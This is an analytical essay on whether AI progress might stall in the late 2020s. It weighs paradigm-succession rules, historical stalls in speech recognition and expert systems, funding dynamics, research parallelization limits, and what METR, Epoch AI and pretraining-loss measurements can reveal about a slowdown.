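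Alexander would probably accept most of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends the rule for "conditions of true ignorance" and says that understanding the process is better. But we are not truly ignorant about AI research. His own list of discoveries has gaps of seven, five and two years since 2010, which gives a rough time scale, and the rule's answer depends heavily on which discovery starts the clock.

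| Discovery that starts the clock | Age in 2026 | Chance of a successor within 2 years | Within 5 years | Year by which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 50% | 71% | 2028 |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings, 2022 | 4 | 33% | 56% | 2030 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% | 36% | 2035 |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% | 24% | 2042 |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 3% | 8% | 2085 |

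A person can choose a row only after deciding what is wrong with current methods. Even then, the dates are imprecise. For example, researchers were already using attention, the central operation of the transformer, for translation in 2014, so the transformer was partly a new arrangement of known parts.

The wait predicted by Alexander's rule also grows as time passes. At the start of 2029, after Clark's deadline, the transformer will be about twelve years old. If it still has no successor, the rule will put the chance of one within two years at 14%, down from 18% in 2026, and the median wait will have grown to twelve years.

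Counting work instead of years shortens the estimated wait. Suppose the number of AI researchers has grown by 25% a year since 2017. At the same growth rate, the total work done since then would double in another 2.8 years. If the chance of a discovery depends on total work, the median wait for the transformer's successor is 2.8 years instead of nine. But new ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures. Alexander counts in years because he thinks the two effects roughly cancel in most fields, but he thinks AI has grown too fast for them to cancel there. He may be right, but the correction depends on how fast research has grown and how quickly ideas have become harder to find, and nobody has measured either well.

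### How good the shelved ideas would have to be

The best evidence for Alexander's "few months" is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers had ready before plain next-word prediction stopped producing gains. Several researchers outside the largest companies are already working on alternatives, including LeCun with his world models.

But if companies won't risk a frontier run on these ideas while scaling works, nobody knows which of them work at full scale. Suppose a company has 20 shelved ideas and can test four at a time. If each batch takes three and a half months, the typical length of a frontier training run, testing all 20 would take 17.5 months.

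| Time since the company began testing | Chance of success so far, if each idea has a 5% chance | If each idea has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 19% | 59% |
| 7 months | 34% | 83% |
| 14 months | 56% | 97% |
| 17.5 months (all 20 tested) | 64% | 99% |

If the available ideas are good, the confusion lasts a few months. If they are long shots, it lasts more than a year, and there is a 36% chance that they all fail and someone has to think of something new. Small-scale tests would help the company choose among the ideas, but they can mislead. Testing by other companies would help only to the extent that their ideas differ.

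A rival to the transformer would also have difficulty starting "from wherever it left off", because developers have spent nearly a decade tuning the transformer and the rival would arrive untuned. It might have to be much better in principle to match the transformer at first. Existing chips might also suit it badly. The transformer succeeded partly because it could process a whole passage of text at once, which suits graphics chips.

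### When speech recognition slowed down

Speech recognition is a recorded case of a method that stopped improving. From the 1980s, speech-to-text programs relied on statistical models of how sounds follow one another. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* quotes the writer Robert Fortner's 2010 claim that accuracy "flat-lined in 2001", before reaching human levels, and that the funding then stopped. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* gives the same account, reporting that accuracy topped out at 80%, that more data and computing power made no difference, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found no change when they checked in 2006. If these accounts are right, this was a paradigm limit in the strict sense.

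The research record shows something milder. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) traces the error rate on recorded telephone conversations between strangers, one of the hardest tests, and puts the human error rate at about 4%. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) adds the last row.

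| Year | Words the best systems got wrong | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | Statistical models |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Statistical models |
| 2004 | 15.2% | Statistical models |
| Early 2010s | 12% to 14% | Neural networks, in much simpler systems |
| 2015 | 8.0% | Neural networks |
| 2017 | 5.5% | Neural networks |

The error rate fell by about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000 and by about 6% a year from 2000 to 2004. Progress slowed but did not stop, though the 2004 figure comes from a different evaluation and the table has no figures for 2005 to 2010. After neural networks took over, the error rate fell faster, by about 17% a year between 2015 and 2017.

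So Alexander was right about the pace, since progress resumed at roughly its old rate, but wrong about the delay. At the pace of the late 1990s, systems would have reached 5.5% in about 2008, but they reached it nine years later, in 2017.

The reason for the nine years matters more than the number. Researchers had already put neural networks into speech recognisers by about 1990, two decades before the approach won out. In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, Hannun (2021) attributes the breakthrough to huge sets of transcribed recordings, rapid progress in graphics chips, and better learning algorithms and network designs. More computing power may have done nothing for the old statistical models, as Fortner says, but the new method could not have worked without it.

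Today's companies already have the chips and much of the data, so two of the three causes would not hold them up, which is a good reason to expect a shorter wait than nine years. The speech recognition case also shows that a shelved idea can turn out to be right. For most of the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks did not look like the answer, and careful researchers had reasonable grounds for leaving them alone.

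### What a stall could do to the money

Everything so far assumes that someone keeps funding the search for new ideas. Investors have paid for larger models because the returns to scaling were predictable. A company can't promise them similarly predictable returns from that search, so a stall could reduce funding for the research needed to end it.

Something like this happened to AI in the late 1980s. Commercial AI then consisted of expert systems, programs that apply thousands of if-then rules written by engineers after interviewing specialists. One of them, XCON, saved the computer maker Digital Equipment millions of dollars a year by working out which parts each customer's order needed. But the rules were hard to keep up to date, and the programs failed on cases that nobody had foreseen. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, specialised computers that ran many of these systems and had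 been worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed as ordinary workstations became cheaper and faster. The American defence research agency DARPA cut its AI spending in the same period, and in 1992 Japan ended its ten-year Fifth Generation computer project without reaching its main goals.

The replacement had been in print since 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation, the algorithm that trains today's neural networks, widely known. Neural networks did not take over the field until about 2012. Better funding in 1990 would not have closed most of that gap, because computers were then thousands of times too slow. The episode is therefore good evidence that investors leave quickly, but weaker evidence that their leaving caused the long wait.

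The airspeed record is a clearer example. In his essay on trends, Alexander describes it as a series of engine technologies, each taking over when the previous one reached its limit. The last reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, no country wanted to pay for another, and the record has stood since 1976.

Money would not vanish from AI overnight. If bigger training runs stopped paying off, companies could move the chips to experiments, and the search might speed up for a year or so. Suppose compute and hiring then stop growing and the pace of the search keeps halving every two and a half years, in line with the tentative guess about algorithmic progress in the comments on Nesov's post. All the searching that ever gets done then adds up to

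2.5 / ln 2 ≈ 3.6 years

of work at the original pace. If a full-pace search has a 30% chance of success each year, it succeeds before it fades in 1 − 0.7^3.6 ≈ 72% of cases. If the yearly chance is 10%, the figure is 32%. A search that kept its funding would succeed within ten years in 97% and 65% of cases.

The halving could not go on forever, since chips keep getting cheaper and universities keep doing research. But the calculation shows why the experts' guesses are so far apart. When funding depends on progress, a delay of intermediate length becomes less likely, because either someone finds the new method while budgets are still large or the field waits a long time for it, as Nesov fears.

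### How much AI could help with the search

In the 1980s, researchers had to look for the next method without much help from the last one. After a stall in 2028, researchers would have AI systems that do most of the engineering, but whether these systems would shorten the search depends on the flaw.

Suppose people working without AI would need ten years to find a new method, and would spend 40% of that time deciding what to try. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the search takes 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 years. If AI also takes over half of the deciding at the same speed, the search takes 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 years. A flaw in reliability or in learning on the job would leave AI useful for nearly all of the work. A flaw in research judgement would be the worst kind, because the search needs that ability most. The new method would then be close to a "human invention", in Clark's phrase, in the literal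 sense.

Adding more copies of the AI would not necessarily help. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models of research contain the implausible assumption that a big enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory whose owners want to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over.

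He proposes that useful research effort equals the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. He sees two limits on the second amount in AI research.

* *Experiments have a sequence.* Many computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods make a single line of experiments shorter.
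* *Researchers have to avoid repeating one another.* A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment bears out the worry about copies, since nearly all the models it tested had the same ideas.

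When experiments must run in sequence, AI agents can save only some of the time. For example, a new method might take eight rounds of experiments, each depending on the last, with one month of planning and coding followed by two months of computing per round. People would need 24 months. AI agents that planned and coded instantly would need 16, and a thousand times as many agents would still need 16. A company could save time by running smaller experiments, or by guessing the results of one round and starting the next early, but it would make more mistakes.

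Trammell thinks that better ways of coordinating agents raise this limit, and he cites Anthropic's teams of cooperating agents as an example. Copies of a model can also share code and records without the years of training that a new human colleague needs, so the first switch to AI researchers might bring a large one-time gain. After that, progress keeps accelerating if coordination improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. If coordination improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automating research raises the rate of progress once, and the rate then stays constant. Trammell says that hardly anyone has measured this, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, to see when the extra agents stop helping.

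He wrote about research that AI has fully automated. Before full automation, the limit should slow research more, because results would also have to wait for people to read them. The limit seems hard to reconcile with the few months of confusion Alexander describes. A single full-scale training run takes up most of that time, and a new method would probably need tests at several scales, one after another.

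### The first two years after a stall

If developers hit a flaw at the end of 2028, the positions make different predictions for 2029 and 2030.

| Position | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Gains stop for some months while companies test shelved ideas | Progress is back at its old pace, less than a year behind the trend |
| Clark | Larger models bring little; AI gets better at engineering, and people still do the inventing | The same, unless someone has had the idea |
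| Nesov | Budgets stop rising, and gains come mostly from cheaper chips | The largest systems are about twice as powerful as at the end of 2028, not twelve times |
| A repeat of speech recognition | Gains continue at well under half the old pace | The same, for several more years |
| Investors lose patience | Companies shift chips from large training runs to experiments | Budgets fall, staff leave and the search starts to slow |

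Alexander's prediction of a delay of "a few months" is the boldest, and it would be the first proved wrong if the old pace had not returned by the end of 2030. A delay of three or four years would still be short by the standards of speech recognition. It seems the most likely outcome if companies keep their budgets, because they would have the chips that earlier researchers lacked but would still have to run the tests in sequence. If the budgets collapse first, Nesov's delay of decades becomes plausible.

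Clark never said how long the delay would last, so his claim is consistent with a delay of almost any length. An AI system could still disprove it by finding the missing idea.

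## What a trend line can show

Alexander, Clark and Nesov disagree about what would follow if AI progress stopped, but all assume that people would know it had stopped. A limit would show up late on a chart of AI ability over time, because a curve that is about to level off looks almost the same as one that isn't.

### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

Technologies with a limit often follow an S-shaped curve, in which growth is exponential at first, slows as the limit gets closer and then stops. The simplest version is the logistic curve. If *L* is the ceiling and *E* is the exponential that the curve follows at the start, the curve's height is

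*y* = *E* / (1 + *E*/*L*).

Write *f* for *y*/*L*, the share of the ceiling reached so far. Rearranging gives

*y* = *E* × (1 − *f*).

The curve therefore falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. It is only 20% below the trend at 20% of its ceiling, and 50% below at half its ceiling.

Suppose the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every four months, and current methods could never get past 60-hour tasks. The table compares this case with one where the limit is 600 hours and one with no limit.

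| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 600 hours | Ceiling of 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months ago | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 8 months ago | 3.8 hours | 3.7 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Now | 15 hours | 14.6 hours | 12 hours |
| In 8 months | 60 hours | 55 hours | 30 hours |
| In 16 months | 240 hours | 171 hours | 48 hours |

With the 60-hour ceiling, AI goes from 20% of its limit to 80% in 16 months. Over that time, progress would still look steady on a chart in hours, with a gain of 18 hours in each eight-month period.

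Real limits need not follow this curve, and nobody knows in advance which shape applies. Processor clock speeds rose for three decades and then stopped rising almost at once, which gave even less warning. On other S-curves growth slows from the start, and the limit would show on a chart much sooner.

### The error bars on 12 hours

METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out. A measurement that loose cannot distinguish 12 hours from 15. The trend's prediction would fall outside the interval only if it were above 66 hours, or 5.5 times the estimate, and by the formula that happens at 82% of the ceiling. Taken alone, the estimate could not have exposed a ceiling as low as 15 hours. (Opus 4.6 actually came out above the previous trend.)

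The interval is wide because METR has few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its current set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) measured human completion times for only five of those. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours. In a March note, METR (2026) recalculated that estimate in several reasonable ways. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success cut it to 9 hours, even though this can only improve the model's record, because it made the fitted curve of success against task length steeper.

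In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) argued that the long-run slope matters more than any one model's figure. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so a twofold error barely changes the slope. Comparisons between models are also somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, since every model attempts the same tasks. These are good reasons to trust the trend since 2019, but looking for a limit requires the slope over the past year. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, have overlapping intervals. The recent doubling time is also uncertain. Task length grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, but about 4.5-fold if it doubles every five and a half, and that difference is large enough to hide a 20% shortfall.

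### An S-curve that fitted the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon figures and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. The best models of that summer had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of three or four hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, which was at least three times that ceiling.

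Yet Ge and colleagues' S-curve had matched the existing data far better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. They had tested both curves on the data used to fit them, and their error measure, in hours rather than doublings, favoured the S-curve. They offered the curve as evidence that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast, and wrote that data alone cannot rule out either shape. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not fit S-curves because the left side of one looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimated ceilings.

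### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A fairer test is to fit each curve to early data and score its predictions of later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April for four measures of ability:

* the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number
* METR's task lengths, on a logarithmic scale
* an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests
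* a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted them to the early releases, measured their error over the next six months, then added one data point and repeated the process. It also checked whether the curves' ranking changed when it dropped a single observation or a tenth of the data.

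On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend might not show up.

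Epoch AI cautioned that several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the growth rate is uncertain. It also noted that, within the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated in the data. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If people disagree in 2029 about whether progress has slowed, a measure like WeirdML V2 may be more useful than better-known ones, because developers have trained less for it.

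### Looking for a bend downwards

Epoch AI was looking for acceleration, and five of its eight curves can only bend upwards. To test for a slowdown, it would need to add curves that flatten and check whether they predicted later releases better than the straight line did.

It would also need a different way of choosing data points. By default, Epoch AI plots only models that set a record on release, as METR used to. If progress stopped, no model would set a record, so the chart would gain no points and the trend line would stay just as steep. Epoch AI also ran a version that carries the best score forward day by day, which would show a stall.

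Epoch AI has since published figures that can be used to estimate how long a slowdown would take to show. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 reasoning models set records on its index, about one every seven and a half weeks, and the record rose by 14 points a year. Epoch AI also drew a band that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. The band's lower edge was 3 points below the trend line in June 2026, and the gap widens slowly after that. Suppose the pace had changed on 9 June, when the record stood close to the line.

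| Pace after 9 June | Points a year | Time until the record falls below the band | Records set in that time, at the old frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 3 months | None |
| Halves | 7 | 6 months | 3 or 4 |
| Drops by a quarter | 10.5 | About 16 months | About 9 |

One release below the band is weak evidence, since about one in twenty would land there by chance. I would want two more, so confirming that the pace had halved would take five or six record-setting releases and most of a year. If the pace halved after about March 2028, the change would still be in doubt when Clark's deadline passed.

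The 60-hour ceiling would show up sooner in the index than in METR's single estimate. If the index rises by the same number of points each time task length doubles, a 20% shortfall in task length lowers it by about 1.5 points, well inside the band. The record would leave the band when AI reached about 40% of the ceiling.

### Choosing the date afterwards

These calculations assume that the forecaster knows when the slowdown started. In practice, people see a bend in a chart and draw one line up to it and another after it.

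Between 5 February and 23 April 2026, the record on Epoch AI's index rose from 156.2 to 161.7, a rate of 26 points a year. From then until 13 August it rose by 0.8, a rate of 2.5 points a year. Someone who fitted a new line to the first period could have announced that progress had nearly doubled in speed, and someone who fitted one to the second could have announced that it had slowed by more than 80%. Yet a single straight line fits the whole period since September 2024 well.

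The more dates a person can choose from, the more likely one will seem to mark a change. If each date has a 5% chance of showing a false break, and the search amounts to ten independent tries, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Picking the best of many dates and testing it as if it were the only one therefore makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Epoch AI searched more responsibly in an earlier study of data up to December 2025. It tested 5,000 possible dates for a break in the index and chose the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024, after which the pace rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. When it repeated the search on resampled data, the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. A model with two trend lines scored better than a model with one in 80% to 90% of the resamples,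 depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters. Progress had very probably sped up, but the date was uncertain by almost a year and a half. The whole interval falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Perhaps reinforcement learning was already helping earlier models, or perhaps 17 data points were too few to place the break.

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model of the spring, raised the same problem. Anthropic (2026) tracked it on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, if the break is placed at the release of Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, gives a range of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date chosen. Todd noted that outside estimates put the model on trend on the public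 index. He thought one model above trend could be a fluke or a sign that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, and suggested waiting for the next one or two big releases. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored half a point above the public trend.

Anyone who plans to judge the methods at the end of 2028 could avoid the problem by naming in advance either the date of the suspected break or an event such as a budget cut. They should also name the measure and the rule for choosing models.

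### Stalls that aren't there

Scores level off once a test runs out of hard questions, as FrontierMath did, and faulty questions can keep them below 100%. Lee explains that a model could not legitimately score much above 93% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. On METR's test, when a model solves the hardest tasks, nothing limits the estimate from above, so the interval widens instead of the line going flat. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it added its last point, for Mythos Preview, in May 2026. To continue, it would need tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours. Lee estimates that paying one programmer to complete a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find one with a month to spare.

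Measuring progress by task length can also distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that task length has grown exponentially, but they warn that the relationship between length and difficulty could change again beyond 30 hours. Even if AI kept improving at the same rate, task length would then seem to stall if difficulty rose more steeply, or shoot up if it levelled off.

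Public models also lag behind private ones. Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. At that point, the best score among Anthropic's public models on Epoch AI's index had risen by less than 3 points in the 16 weeks since Opus 4.6, a rate of about 9 points a year. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Fable 5, and the best public score rose by nearly 5 points. METR's list also has gaps. It has no estimate for GPT-5.5, for example, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models.

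Finally, releases come in bunches. After Fable 5 set its record on 9 June, at least two months passed without a new one, even though OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Opus 5 during that time. The record would have had to stand until about 17 September to fall below Epoch AI's 90% band. Epoch AI also tried filling in the days between records with a straight line. This stops a crowded month from counting as fast progress, but it can't fill in a gap until the next record arrives.

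### A one-time gain that looks like a trend

The opposite mistake is to see a steady trend in gains that cannot continue. Suppose developers raise the share of training compute they spend on reinforcement learning from 0.5% to 5% and then 50% over two years, while total training compute grows 3.55-fold a year, Nesov's figure for the years before 2028. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 35-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total. If gains are proportional to the logarithm of compute, the yearly gains from reinforcement learning drop by nearly two-thirds. A trend line fitted to the first two years would not predict this drop.

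Ge and colleagues put a similar idea into mathematical form. They multiplied several S-curves together, each standing for a technology that matures at a different time, and proved that the product can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. In their account, larger models and more data drove progress until about 2024, and reasoning took over as those gains faded. If nothing replaced reasoning, progress would level off. They estimated that reasoning would reach its turning point on 6 June 2026.

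Their account would explain how a trend could run smoothly for seven years and then stop. But part of it already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving faster in 2026 rather than levelling off. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models also held for 21 months, through the last record it includes.

If the gains from reinforcement learning do run out, growth in Epoch AI's index might fall from 14 points a year back to about 6, the rate for models without reasoning. That would only mean that developers had used up a one-time boost, though many people would call it a stall and some would call it a flaw in the paradigm. Ge and colleagues argue for estimating each component separately. A forecaster with one curve for pretraining and another for reinforcement learning could see one of them flatten while the total was still on trend.

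## Measurements that separate a limit from a slowdown

When AI progress flattens, a forecaster can distinguish a limit from a shortage of inputs by dividing the gains by the inputs developers used at the time. The forecaster has to do this separately for each component of progress, because pretraining might be short of compute while reinforcement learning has plenty.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. On a logarithmic scale, fourfold growth is about 0.6 of a tenfold increase. Anthropic's internal capability index rose by about 15 points a year until late 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. If spending kept to its trend, the index rose by about 25 points (15 / 0.6) per tenfold increase in spending before the change and by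 about 48 points (29 / 0.6) after it.

If the index slowed to 7 points a year while spending still grew fourfold a year, a tenfold increase in spending would add only 12 points. If spending growth had also slowed, to 1.9-fold a year, a tenfold increase would still add 25 points, as in 2025.

The table shows how four possible causes of a slowdown would affect five measurements. A worn-out test is one with no hard questions left.

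| Measurement | Paradigm limit | Slower inputs | Outside brake | Worn-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Flat although compute for pretraining keeps growing | Falls more slowly, but as far as before for each tenfold increase in compute | No new readings for a while, then the old pace | Keeps falling |
| AI's share of research | Levels off, and people keep the same tasks from one model to the next | Rises more slowly | Stops or drops on the date of a known rule | Keeps rising |
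| Real work compared with tests | Tests improve and real work doesn't, or both stop | Both slow together | Both stop together | Real work improves while the test is flat |
| Cost of each further gain | Climbs at every company | About the same | About the same for work that continues | Climbs on that test only |
| Tasks that nobody trained for | Stop improving first | Slow down with the rest | Stop with the rest | Keep improving |

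### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text or code that it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of *x* means that the model typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of e⁻ˣ. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a probability of 37%, and GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 to 40%. In 2026 the loss fell below 0.8. The model that started producing OpenAI's major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

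Nearly all of the improvement in loss after GPT-4 came in 2026. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. AI still improved a great deal in those years because developers were training models to reason. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures.

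| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was a larger model without reasoning training, so its 10-point lead over GPT-4o roughly indicates the gain from better pretraining alone. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

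Pretraining loss began falling faster than ever in early 2026, after nearly three flat years. Someone looking only at the loss chart at the end of 2025 could have concluded that pretraining had reached its limit. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models and found that the decline sped up sevenfold, from 0.022 a year until February 2026 to 0.156 a year after that.

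A sceptic would have gone wrong by looking at the gains without the inputs. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) says it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, added two years of ordinary improvements by human researchers, and then scaled up several times using compute it already had. gw calls this the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR's note for leaving it out. OpenAI largely agrees. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

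If gw is right, part of the new pace is a one-time catch-up. OpenAI predicts further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take five or six months at 0.156 a year, but 17 to 22 months at about 0.043 a year, the average over the three and a half years since GPT-4. A fall in the pace from 0.156 to 0.043 during 2027 could simply mean that OpenAI had used up its backlog, even though it would look alarming on a chart.

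Loss also has a floor, because programmers make arbitrary choices that even a perfect model couldn't predict. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in less than five years, so the decline has to slow at some point. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. If it is at 0.50, a fall from 0.76 to 0.73 removes 12% of the avoidable error. If it is at 0.70, the same fall removes half. OpenAI therefore expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor. A flat loss would be evidence of a paradigm limit only if the finished models had also stopped improving.

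The record may be less reliable than it looks. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the code sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into fragments, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits the same code into 5% fewer fragments, each fragment is harder to predict, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale. The new tokeniser would then account for some of the flat stretch. The fall in 2026 came long after the change, so the new tokeniser cannot explain it.

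Better comparisons are possible. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested MAI-2 on the same code with the same tokeniser and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which would remove the tokeniser problem. Kaplan's objection would still apply, because developers can greatly improve a model with reinforcement learning without changing its loss. He also warned that companies would learn to manipulate the number if limits on development were based on it.

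### How much faster research is going

The best outside evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. According to extracts in Mowshowitz's newsletter, METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR credited AI with most of the current acceleration but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

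METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it saw more data. For anyone looking for a limit, this is the weakest part of the evidence, and outsiders can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions. Chan and Huamani quote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements.

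Outsiders can still refit the public data points. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that the index also fits a one-time jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR rejects a jump with no change in slope, but this combination is compatible with its interval. If the combination is right, the lasting acceleration is smaller than it looks. If the index's growth fell back to 25 points a year in 2027, for example, that might be the true slope after the jump rather than the first sign of a limit.

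METR's estimate is well below what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR has collected other self-reports of around 2 and 4 times, and it doubts that such surveys are well calibrated. However, a twelvefold speed-up for individuals can coexist with a twofold speed-up for the company. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, the whole would go

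1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2 times faster.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August. Even if that work had taken no time, research would have gone only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times faster. To double the speed of research, AI must also have sped up much of the work that people led. METR's interviews support this, since staff said the gains came mainly from AI assistance. The share of work that AI leads and the speed of research can therefore change separately, so a forecaster should track both. If the share stuck at 60% while research kept speeding up, people would still be doing something that AI could not take over.

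By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent time as a day. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the figure per researcher had reached 5.7 by October, up from 0.5. Agent time is an input, however, and the rate of capability gains has changed much less. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. The two indices combine different benchmarks, so the difference may mean little. On these figures, an elevenfold increase in agent labour went with at most a 17% faster rise in capability.

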